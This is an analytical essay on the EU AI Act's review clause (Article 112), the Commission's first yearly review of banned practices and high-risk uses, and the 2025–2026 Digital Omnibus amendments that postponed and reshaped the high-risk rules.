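# The EU AI Act's review clause and the 2025–2026 Digital Omnibus amendments

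## The AI Act's timetable and what it means for a law to adapt

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its rules due to apply later, in stages. Article 112 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review the law at set dates. On 19 November 2025, before most of those reviews were due, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), a bill to postpone and simplify the rules for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. The dispute is over whether the amendments adapt the law as its drafters intended or weaken it under pressure from industry. Judging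 this requires some knowledge of how the Act works and definitions of adapting and weakening a law.

### Risk categories and application dates

Recital 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists several aims: a well-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation.

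The Act sorts AI systems by risk into four categories, which the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets out. Article 5 bans practices of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements in areas such as risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. A third group is subject to transparency duties; providers of systems that generate synthetic images or text, for example, must mark the output. The Act leaves systems of minimal or no risk largely unregulated.

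A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. An Annex I system is a product already covered by EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. An Annex III system stands alone and is high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment and education. A typical example is software that sorts CVs for a recruiter. However, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) note in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that a listed system counts as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk.

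A law in force binds nobody until its application date. Article 113 staggered those dates, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page preserves the original wording:

| Original application date | Rules that would bind from that day |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties, and the rules on bodies that assess conformity |
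| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including the duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for Annex I systems |

The Omnibus has since moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I). A rule can also apply before anyone is in place to enforce it. The bans applied from February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them followed only in August 2026.

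### How harmonised standards work

The requirements for high-risk systems are general. Article 15 requires a provider, the firm that develops a system, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Frohnapfel and colleagues show that the Act does not define accuracy, and that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the state of the art. Two CV-sorting programs may be right about the same share of applicants and still reject different people, so a rejected applicant can learn little from an overall score about how reliable the decision was in their own case. To comply, a provider has to know which measure to use and what result is good enough.

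Harmonised standards supply that detail. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. The method comes from EU product-safety law, in which the legislator sets essential requirements and leaves the engineering to standards bodies and industry experts.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how standards for the Act are developed. The Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts. Experts from industry, academia and civil society can join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend but do not draft. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the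 EU's Official Journal.

Only that last step gives the standard its legal effect, the "presumption of conformity". If a provider has followed the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Providers don't have to use a standard, but those that don't must work out for themselves what "appropriate" means and bear the risk of getting it wrong.

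In practice, the timetable therefore depended on the standards, although Article 113 fixed calendar dates that were not conditional on their publication. CEN and CENELEC had planned to publish in 2025, which would have given providers some months to test and document their systems before August 2026. But their committees work by consensus, and the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, reported that they had often struggled to agree on new work items and their scope. The standards ran late, and the Omnibus gives this as one reason for the new dates. As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity.

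### Three ways to change the Act

The Commission can alter parts of the Act by itself through a delegated act. The EU treaties confine such acts to the "non-essential elements" of a law and require the law to grant the power expressly. Article 7 grants this power for the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission may add or modify a use if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It may also delete a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that deletion would not lower the overall level of protection.

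So the list can grow or shrink only within the eight areas, and adding a ninth requires legislation. The Commission's report states that any change to the prohibited practices also requires legislation. The application dates cannot be changed by delegated act either, because Article 113 does not appear among the powers delegated in the European Commission's *Article 97* text.

Article 97 also requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act, and to notify Parliament and the Council at the same time once it has. Either institution can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more, but neither can amend the act.

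Legislation can change everything that a delegated act cannot: the bans, the eight areas, the dates, the aims, and Article 112 itself. It needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which can amend the text as they negotiate. The process need not be slow, since the Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

*Article 112* requires the Commission to submit legislative proposals after a review "if necessary", taking into account developments in technology and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. If the Commission finds a gap in the list of banned practices during a review, it has committed to sending its findings to Parliament and the Council and considering a proposal, but not to making one.

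The Commission can also propose an amendment at any time, without a prior review, because the treaties give it a general right to initiate legislation. It proposed the Omnibus this way, six months before it issued its first report under Article 112.

Article 112 gives the Commission no new right to propose legislation, and a proposal that follows a review has no more legal force than one made without a review. With a review, Parliament and the Council first receive a report of the evidence, and they can check the later proposal against it.

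### Review clauses, sunset clauses and Article 97

A review clause requires an evaluation by a set date, but whatever the evaluators find, the law stays in force unless someone acts to change it. A sunset clause ends a rule or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it, so those who want to keep it have to win the argument for it again.

Article 112 is a review clause, and the Act as a whole has no expiry date. A catalogue entry for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) gives its end of validity as 31 December 9999, a placeholder such databases use for laws with no end date.

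Article 97 is harder to classify because it resembles a sunset clause but renews by default. The power to adopt delegated acts under Article 7 runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the current period ends. The first deadline for objecting is about 1 May 2029. The Commission must report on the delegation nine months before the period ends, about six months before that deadline.

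The power thus continues if neither institution acts, as it would under a review clause. The only remaining feature of a sunset clause is that one institution can end the power without the other's consent. But Article 97 also lets either institution revoke the power at any time during the five years, so the expiry date adds only a report and an occasion to use a veto they already have. Article 97 is therefore closer in substance to a review clause than to a sunset clause.

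If Parliament objected in 2029, the Commission would lose its delegated power to change the rules, but every duty in the Act would stand. Annex III, the high-risk list, would stay as it was until Parliament and the Council legislated to change it. The Commission's yearly review of that list and the bans, which Article 112 ties to the period of delegation, would also stop.

### Planned adaptation

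The literature on adaptive regulation calls regulation adaptive only if it is designed in advance to be revised in light of evidence about how it works. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) identifies two requirements, a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

They looked for such programmes in US federal regulation, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found few. They excluded more than half of the 32 reported initiatives they began with, either because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it had not changed any rule in substance. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had kept one.

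They set aside some of the remainder as "changing without learning", where an agency altered or scrapped rules without a concerted attempt to find out what the rules had done. They set aside others as "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which those studies had been used to adjust the rules. These exclusions left five programmes.

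The most developed of the five is the one that sets limits on outdoor air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review each limit every five years. Policy officials consider a new limit only after agency scientists have compiled the evidence on a pollutant and a committee of outside specialists has checked it. The agency often missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. Still, many of the limits changed, some becoming tighter and some looser. For airborne particles, the reviews also changed what the agency measured. It began with visible smoke, then moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller particles to illness.

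In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. The history of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, suggests why. In 1974, cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's recommendations on the problem. Congress made the Board independent in 1975.

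The survey yields five tests of whether a change to a law is adaptive:

1. The legislator planned the revision in advance. This is the prior commitment in McCray and colleagues' definition.
2. Somebody gathered evidence on how the rule works. This is the other half of the definition.
3. The change follows from the evidence. Otherwise it is changing without learning.
4. The aims stay constant while the means change. McCray and colleagues do not state this as a condition, but the air-pollution case fits it: the agency changed what it measured, and went on trying to protect health.
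5. The rule can move in both directions. This too is an inference from the air-pollution limits. A procedure that could only ever loosen a rule, or only tighten it, would have settled the answer before the evidence came in.

The fourth test, whether the law's aims have stayed constant, is hard to apply to the AI Act because the Act has several aims. An amendment that lightens a duty may help innovation but reduce protection. The result then depends on how much of one aim the legislator has traded for another.

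Changing a rule can hurt those who must comply with it, especially those who prepared early for the old version, and this may be part of the reason adaptation is rare. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make somebody comply with a rule that may soon be softened or removed, and they speculate that firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) urges agencies to count the costs of regulatory change along with its benefits, though it also favours designing some rules so that an agency can test and readjust them. How regulated parties can cope with flexible rules was one of the two main questions at a 2016 conference summarised in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*.

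McCray and colleagues observe that most revisions are forced by events rather than made through planned adaptation, either because a rule fails to prevent some visible calamity or because its opponents undermine its legitimacy. Such a revision may still be a good one, and it does not prove that an industry has captured the regulator.

### Regulatory capture

People often use "capture" for any regulatory failure that suits an industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, quotes a newspaper columnist who inferred from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill that the regulator had become a rubber stamp for BP. Carpenter and Moss grant that such charges are perhaps plausible. But a disaster can also result from ignorance or a small budget.

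Carpenter and Moss's own definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is more demanding. Capture means that regulation, in its text or application, turns away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. This must happen "consistently or repeatedly" and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". According to the review, Carpenter and Moss complain that most allegations of capture come without any rigorous attempt to prove a cause.

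Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest was and show that the rule moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. A single concession is not enough. They must also show that the industry's own efforts caused the movement, which is usually the hardest part. Firms lobby on most rules that affect them, and a legislator may adopt a change they asked for because of a technical problem or an economic policy of its own that would have led to the same change anyway. A match between a lobbyist's request and the final text shows that the industry got what it wanted, but not why.

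The public interest is hard to define as well. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means shifting policy towards industry and away from statutory intent. This test works for an agency that strays from its mandate, but less well when the legislature amends the statute, because the amended text becomes the new statement of intent. Amendments to the AI Act are better judged against the original law's aims, even though these include support for innovation.

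Capture also varies in degree, and Carpenter places it on a spectrum from weak to strong. Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators and always defeat the public interest. An industry may have shaped one article of a law but not the next, so an amending law with dozens of changes may be adaptive in some and captured in others.

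## What Article 112 requires and what the first review found

Seven of the thirteen paragraphs in Article 112 give the Commission a task with a date. In the European Commission's online edition of the article, the tasks are these:

| Due | What the Commission must assess | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Every year after the Act's entry into force | The uses listed in Annex III and the practices banned by Article 5 | Yearly, until the Commission's delegated powers end |
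| 2 August 2028 | The area headings of Annex III, the list of systems with transparency duties, and the system of supervision | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
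| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement during the Act's first years | No |

The yearly assessment covers individual uses within the eight areas of Annex III, but not the areas themselves. If a new kind of system outside these areas causes serious harm, Article 112 does not oblige the Commission to consider adding a ninth until August 2028.

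Under paragraph 4, the Commission's four-yearly reports on Annex III areas, transparency and supervision must cover the money, equipment and staff of the national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed, and the standards adopted so far. They must also state how many firms have entered the market since the Act began to apply, and how many of them are small or medium-sized. The evaluation of the AI Office must cover whether it needs more powers and resources. The possible need for a separate EU agency is part of the reviews due in 2029 and 2031.

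The Omnibus did not change any of these dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, contains changes to Articles 97, 111 and 113 but none to Article 112, even though the high-risk rules now start later.

### Mandatory reports and optional proposals

The Commission must carry out every assessment in the table, but it can choose whether to propose changes to the law. Under paragraph 10 it submits proposals "if necessary", and under paragraphs 3 and 13 the reports of 2029 and 2031 come with a proposal "where appropriate". It must take into account the views of Parliament, the Council and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives), but it need not follow them. It could therefore report a gap in the law and propose nothing without clearly breaching Article 112.

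Article 112 sets no consequence for a late report. It requires the Commission to publish only the general evaluation and the report on energy standards. The Commission must send its yearly findings to Parliament and the Council, and it has chosen to publish them.

Paragraph 10 lists technology, health and safety, fundamental rights and "the state of progress in the information society" as considerations for proposals to amend the Act. Neither this list nor the rest of Article 112 mentions the cost of complying with the Act. The closest measure is the count of firms entering the market. A low number might be a sign that the rules are too expensive, but it would not show how much compliance costs or whether the rules were the reason for the low number.

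The list in paragraph 10 does not mention costs, but it begins with "in particular", so it is not exhaustive and the Commission may weigh them too. Recital 40 of the amending regulation, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, justifies the Omnibus's new dates partly by the risk of "a significant increase in implementation costs". One of the main reasons for the largest change to the Act so far is thus missing from the Act's review clause. The Commission can propose amendments without a review, so this does not make the change improper, but it is hard to present the postponement as a product of Article 112.

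### A late start and two legal tests

The first yearly assessment was due in August 2025. That June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, that the Commission had postponed it until the autumn because the rules on general-purpose AI models were about to apply and took priority. The assessment was still unfinished in March 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission now meant to complete it in April. The Commission issued the report, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

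August 2025 was arguably not a binding deadline, because Article 113 gives Article 112 no application date of its own, which would place it under the general date of 2 August 2026. However, Article 112(1) counts the years from the Act's entry into force in 2024. The European Commission does not argue in its report that the deadline was non-binding, and it describes monitoring and revision as applying even before the rules under review apply.

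The Commission used a different test for each of the two lists. The Act does not state when a practice deserves a ban, so the Commission inferred two conditions from the purpose of Article 5, and both must hold:

- A new or emerging practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the existing bans do not cover it.
- A gap remains despite other EU legislation that applies to the practice.

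The Commission reserves bans for practices that are "particularly harmful and abusive", so a practice that is merely risky would not qualify.

For Annex III, the Commission applied Article 7's test of equal or greater risk. The Commission compares a new use with those already listed on factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the kind of data it processes, and how severe and probable the harm is. It has some discretion in weighing these factors, but it cannot add a use just because the use is new or the public is concerned about it.

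Because the test is comparative, a use can carry a real risk and stay off the list. For example, the Commission considered cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density to be a form of law enforcement, one of the eight areas, but concluded that they pose less risk than the police uses already in Annex III. Traffic offences are usually administrative matters with milder consequences than criminal ones, and crowd monitoring for safety does not directly affect fundamental rights.

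### The evidence

The European Commission drew on three bodies of evidence: the views of member states, a public consultation, and a database of AI incidents.

Four subgroups of the AI Board discussed the lists between 13 May and 5 June 2025. Most member states present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change Annex III, and seven wrote to say so. In both cases, they cited a lack of experience. The bans had applied for only a few months, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The member states were in effect asking to wait, so their answers are weak evidence that the lists are right.

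The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses, 409 from organisations and 138 from individuals. The organisations included 150 companies, 93 associations and 56 civil society groups. Slightly more than 10% of respondents wanted further prohibitions, and around 20% wanted to add to Annex III or extend it. Most did not ask the Commission to remove anything from either list.

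These shares probably understate the demand for change. The consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules but included several questions on the lists, and the Commission counted everyone who skipped those questions as satisfied with the lists. It did not publish the share among those who answered. The lack of demand for removals is interesting because companies were the largest group of respondents, but it is weak evidence about the later dispute over the Omnibus, because a company can accept that its hiring software belongs on the high-risk list and still want later deadlines or less paperwork.

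The incidents came mainly from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports of harm or near-harm from public sources, mostly the news media. It listed 3,791 incidents for 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them in two steps.

It first set aside incidents irrelevant to the two lists. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% concerned Annex I systems, mostly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others involved unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address, or risks that had not yet caused harm.

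That left around 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, for closer study. About two thirds of these concerned practices that Article 5 bans or that seemed serious enough to test against the conditions for a ban. The other third fell within the areas of Annex III. In the second step, the Commission checked whether existing entries already covered each incident, and those in Annex III often did. Typical cases were software that scans CVs and an algorithm that led to needless investigations by flagging housing benefit recipients as possible fraudsters.

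The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete and unverified, that many of its incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries are often too short to show which rule would apply. It therefore gives few figures for the second step and uses phrases such as "a considerable number" or "a substantial portion" instead. Readers cannot tell how many incidents involved sexual deepfakes and how many involved fraud.

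Because the database relies on news reports, it probably also overrepresents visible harms. Journalists report on fake nude images of real people, but a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. If the sample is skewed in this way, the database is more useful for finding missing bans than missing high-risk uses.

### One gap and a watch list

In its conclusions, the European Commission identified only one "potential regulatory gap", which concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

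The Commission concluded that two existing bans that seemed relevant do not cover apps that undress people in photographs, because both bans are about influencing people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. An undressing app does not manipulate the person in the photograph into doing anything, and that person may not even know the app exists.

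This reasoning satisfies the first of the Commission's two conditions for a ban. The report has no comparable analysis of the second, which is whether other EU law leaves a gap. EU directives on child sexual abuse and on violence against women already cover some of the same conduct, and the Omnibus states that the conduct may also be a crime. The Commission observes generally that other laws address a problem in different ways and may not cover all of it. That may well be true here, since criminal law mainly applies to the person who makes an image, while a ban under the Act can also apply to the company that sells the tool. But the Commission did not make this argument, which may be why it called the gap only "potential".

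It left everything else on both lists as it was, and marked a number of systems for monitoring:

| System or practice | Who or what drew attention to it | Why the Commission proposed no change |
|---|---|---|
| AI for developing or spreading malware | One member state | Other EU laws seemed to cover the risk |
| Emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration | Consultation | No evidence that the high-risk duties are too weak |
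| Manipulative interfaces and addictive design | Consultation | Existing bans cover the worst cases, and consumer and platform law may cover others |
| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation and incidents | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Companion and mental-support chatbots | One member state and consultation | Several existing rules apply in part, with unknown effect |
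| Decisions on driving, firearms or explosives licences | One member state | Little evidence of high risk |
| Tenant screening, further types of insurance, debt collection | Consultation | Too little data on use and harm |
| Critical infrastructure beyond safety components | Consultation | Too little data on use and harm |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Other rules cover part of it, and guidelines may clarify the rest |

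The chatbots show how a system can fall between the Act's categories. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device, which has to meet strict rules. One that manipulates users into serious harm may fall under the bans. One that reads users' emotions is high-risk under the biometrics heading of Annex III. If a companion app does none of these things, its main duty under the Act is to tell users they are talking to a machine, although data protection law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, may add further duties.

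The Commission acknowledged that most self-help chatbots do not match any use currently listed in Annex III. Before considering an amendment, it wants to see how the existing provisions work in practice and collect more evidence once the high-risk rules apply. The narrow scope of the yearly review may also matter, because if companion chatbots belong to none of the eight areas, the Commission cannot add them by delegated act, however much evidence it collects.

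### How far "too early" explains the result

The European Commission, like the member states, concluded that it was too early to answer most other questions. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also unfinished, so officials had to classify systems using only the text of the Act.

This explanation is stronger for some questions than for others. Judging whether the high-risk duties give enough protection against emotion recognition at a border requires observing those duties in operation. But the Commission can identify a harmful practice that the Act does not cover without such experience. It found the gap on sexual deepfakes by reading Article 5 and looking at what was happening, before any authority could enforce any of the bans. It could have examined companion chatbots the same way, and to some extent it did.

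The report's evidence was also older than its publication date suggests. The Commission wrote that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would become possible once they had applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than fifteen months when the report was published, but the consultations and the incident data had ended by 18 July 2025, less than six months after the bans began to apply. Most of the period that the incident data covered came before the bans.

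The review had the prior commitment that McCray and colleagues look for in planned adaptation, and it included an organised effort to gather facts. It gathered facts about the harms AI causes rather than the effects of the Act, because most of the Act had not yet had any effect. The review could therefore help to decide what the law should cover, but it offered almost no basis for deciding whether the high-risk duties were too heavy, too light or too early.

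### The report and the political agreement

While the Commission was finishing its report, Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Omnibus. They closed the gap before the Commission had formally reported it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The incident data end |
| 18 July 2025 | The public consultation closes |
| August 2025 | The first yearly assessment falls due |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
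| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council agree on the Omnibus, including a ban on "nudification" apps |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission issues its report on the first assessment |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban starts to apply |

The date of the agreement comes from the European Commission's press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), and the last date comes from its news item *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The report came 13 days after the agreement.

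Even so, the text that the European Commission sent to the Council does not mention the agreement, and a footnote describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation. *The European Commission has published an annual report* (digitalGOV, 2026), a summary on a Portuguese government portal, says instead that the report refers to the agreement of 7 May. The summary links to a Commission web page about the report, and the reference may come from that page. The summary also names the wrong parties to the agreement, the Commission and Parliament instead of Parliament and the Council. The text sent to the Council is the better authority on whether the report mentions the agreement.

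The published report cannot have prompted the ban, but the Commission's legal analysis may have contributed to it. Bertuzzi reported that by March 2026 the Commission had told MEP Sergey Lagodinsky in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers and governments were already pushing for an explicit prohibition by then, so they did not need a yearly review to notice the problem. The letter would have supported their case by confirming that the Act needed an amendment.

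The legislators referred to the review clause in Recital 10 of the Omnibus, which, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says that Article 112(1) requires the bans to be kept under review. The recital justifies the new bans by pointing to "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of such systems, but cites no finding from the Commission's assessment. The Commission and the legislators reached the same conclusion about sexual deepfakes, but the amendment came through ordinary legislative bargaining.

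The European Commission wrote that its next yearly assessment was due in 2026, but no second report appears to have come out by early December. The Commission planned to collect data for that assessment with the AI Board and national authorities, paying particular attention to the systems on its watch list. It also hoped to learn from regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which firms test AI systems before selling them, but the Omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to have one running. Enforcement of the bans, which became possible in August 2026, is likely to supply evidence sooner.

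## What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed, and why

The official reason for postponing the high-risk duties is that the means of complying with them were late. In recital 2 of the amending regulation, the legislators write that delays to standards, national authorities and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In recital 40, they also cite delays to common specifications and guidance, and conclude that the original date of 2 August 2026 was no longer justified.

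The standards bodies were responsible for only part of the delay. Member states appoint the national authorities, and the Commission writes the guidelines and can adopt common specifications, so the institutions that postponed the duties had also caused part of the delay. In November 2025, the Commission's proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines still in preparation. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The recitals don't state how many national authorities were missing.

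### How late the standards were

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request in spring 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's document register. The duties for Annex III systems were to start that same month, so providers would have had no time to prepare even if the standards had arrived on time.

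A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let the AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry ends positively, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The drafting committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so a standard can be published while objections to it are still open. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

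CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard to appear, EN 18286. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning a provider's internal procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained its legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers therefore had one finished standard on 2 August 2026 and none that gave a presumption of conformity, so the official reason is accurate as far as standards are concerned.

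As of early December 2026, EN 18286 still appears to be the only standard with that effect. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, 2026) both went out for enquiry in May. The cybersecurity standard is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027. If the Commission takes three months to approve it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have less than eight months to apply it before the new Annex III date.

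The process for making the standards has also drawn complaints. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Conditional and fixed dates

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should not start until it had formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would have applied to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. If the decision came late or never came, they would still have applied to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

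Parliament and the Council dropped the decision and kept the two final dates. The decision could only have brought the duties forward, so the adopted law starts them no earlier than the proposal would have. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 February 2027, for example, the Annex III duties would have applied from 1 August 2027, four months earlier than they now will. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems.

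Given the state of the standards, the legislators probably gave up a few months at most, unless the decision would have been based on guidelines alone. The proposal listed standards, common specifications and guidelines as measures that "may" count, and did not state which were essential.

The conditional date meant that firms would not have to comply before the tools existed. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes this as preventing a compliance gap. But the firm also noted that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, and it advised clients to keep preparing. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), from a society for technology lawyers, warned that the uncertain timing could add complexity. The design would also have given the industry experts who help draft the standards an incentive to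 work slowly, since delay would have postponed their own employers' duties until the final dates at the latest.

Fixed dates let firms budget and authorities recruit, and nobody gains time by drafting slowly. But the original timetable also had fixed dates, and it failed because the standards weren't ready. Under recital 40, the Commission should have the support measures in place "in due time", but recitals are not binding. The articles set deadlines for some of the guidance but none for finishing the standards. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring a system after sale, which could leave providers three months to use it. The proposal would have given them six months from the readiness decision, provided the decision came early enough.

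If the standards are delayed again, only another amending law can change the dates. The proposal had the same weakness, because its final dates would have applied whether or not the standards existed.

### From proposal to law

After the proposal of 19 November 2025, the Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators had hoped to reach a deal in late April but were still divided over Annex I products, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. They reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Annex III duties would otherwise have started to apply six days later.

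The deadline put pressure on the negotiators. In comments held by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim of a new prohibition that Spain had suggested, but objected to letting it delay the Omnibus.

### Lighter, moved and stricter rules

Apart from the dates, the main changes fall into three groups. Parliament and the Council altered much of what the Commission had proposed:

| Direction | Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
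|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | AI literacy of staff | Firms lose their duty; the Commission and member states encourage training | Firms must support literacy but need not guarantee any level |
| Lighter | Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| Lighter | Definition of a safety component | Unchanged | Narrower |
| Lighter | Mid-sized firms | Several concessions for small firms extended to them | Largely as proposed |
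| Lighter | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 February 2027 | Extra time until 2 December 2026 |
| Moved | Machinery | Stays under the Act | Moves to the EU's machinery law |
| Moved | Overlap with other product-safety laws | No power to limit duties | Commission may limit duties where product law protects equally |
| Stricter | Prohibited practices | No additions | Two additions |
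| Stricter | AI Office | Wider remit, with powers to be defined later | Wider remit, with powers defined in the law |

Software used in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk duties if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must still register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed removing this requirement because it considered registration disproportionate for systems that are not high-risk. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) restored the requirement in a simpler form, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

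Under the adopted law, the entry no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still document its reasons and show them to an authority on request. Outsiders can therefore find out that a provider claims an exemption, but not its reasons for claiming it.

The term **safety component** helps determine which Annex I systems are high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance do not count. Software that only shortens waiting times for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger passengers. This failure test is an important safeguard because the provider decides the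 intended purpose.

The Digital Omnibus makes concessions to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. They may use simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, and they face lower maximum fines. The legislators also let most small and medium-sized firms simplify their quality management, which previously only microenterprises could do.

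The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, AI in machinery will not have to meet a full equivalent of the Act's requirements until the new ones apply.

For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit. It may limit a duty only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to add duties.

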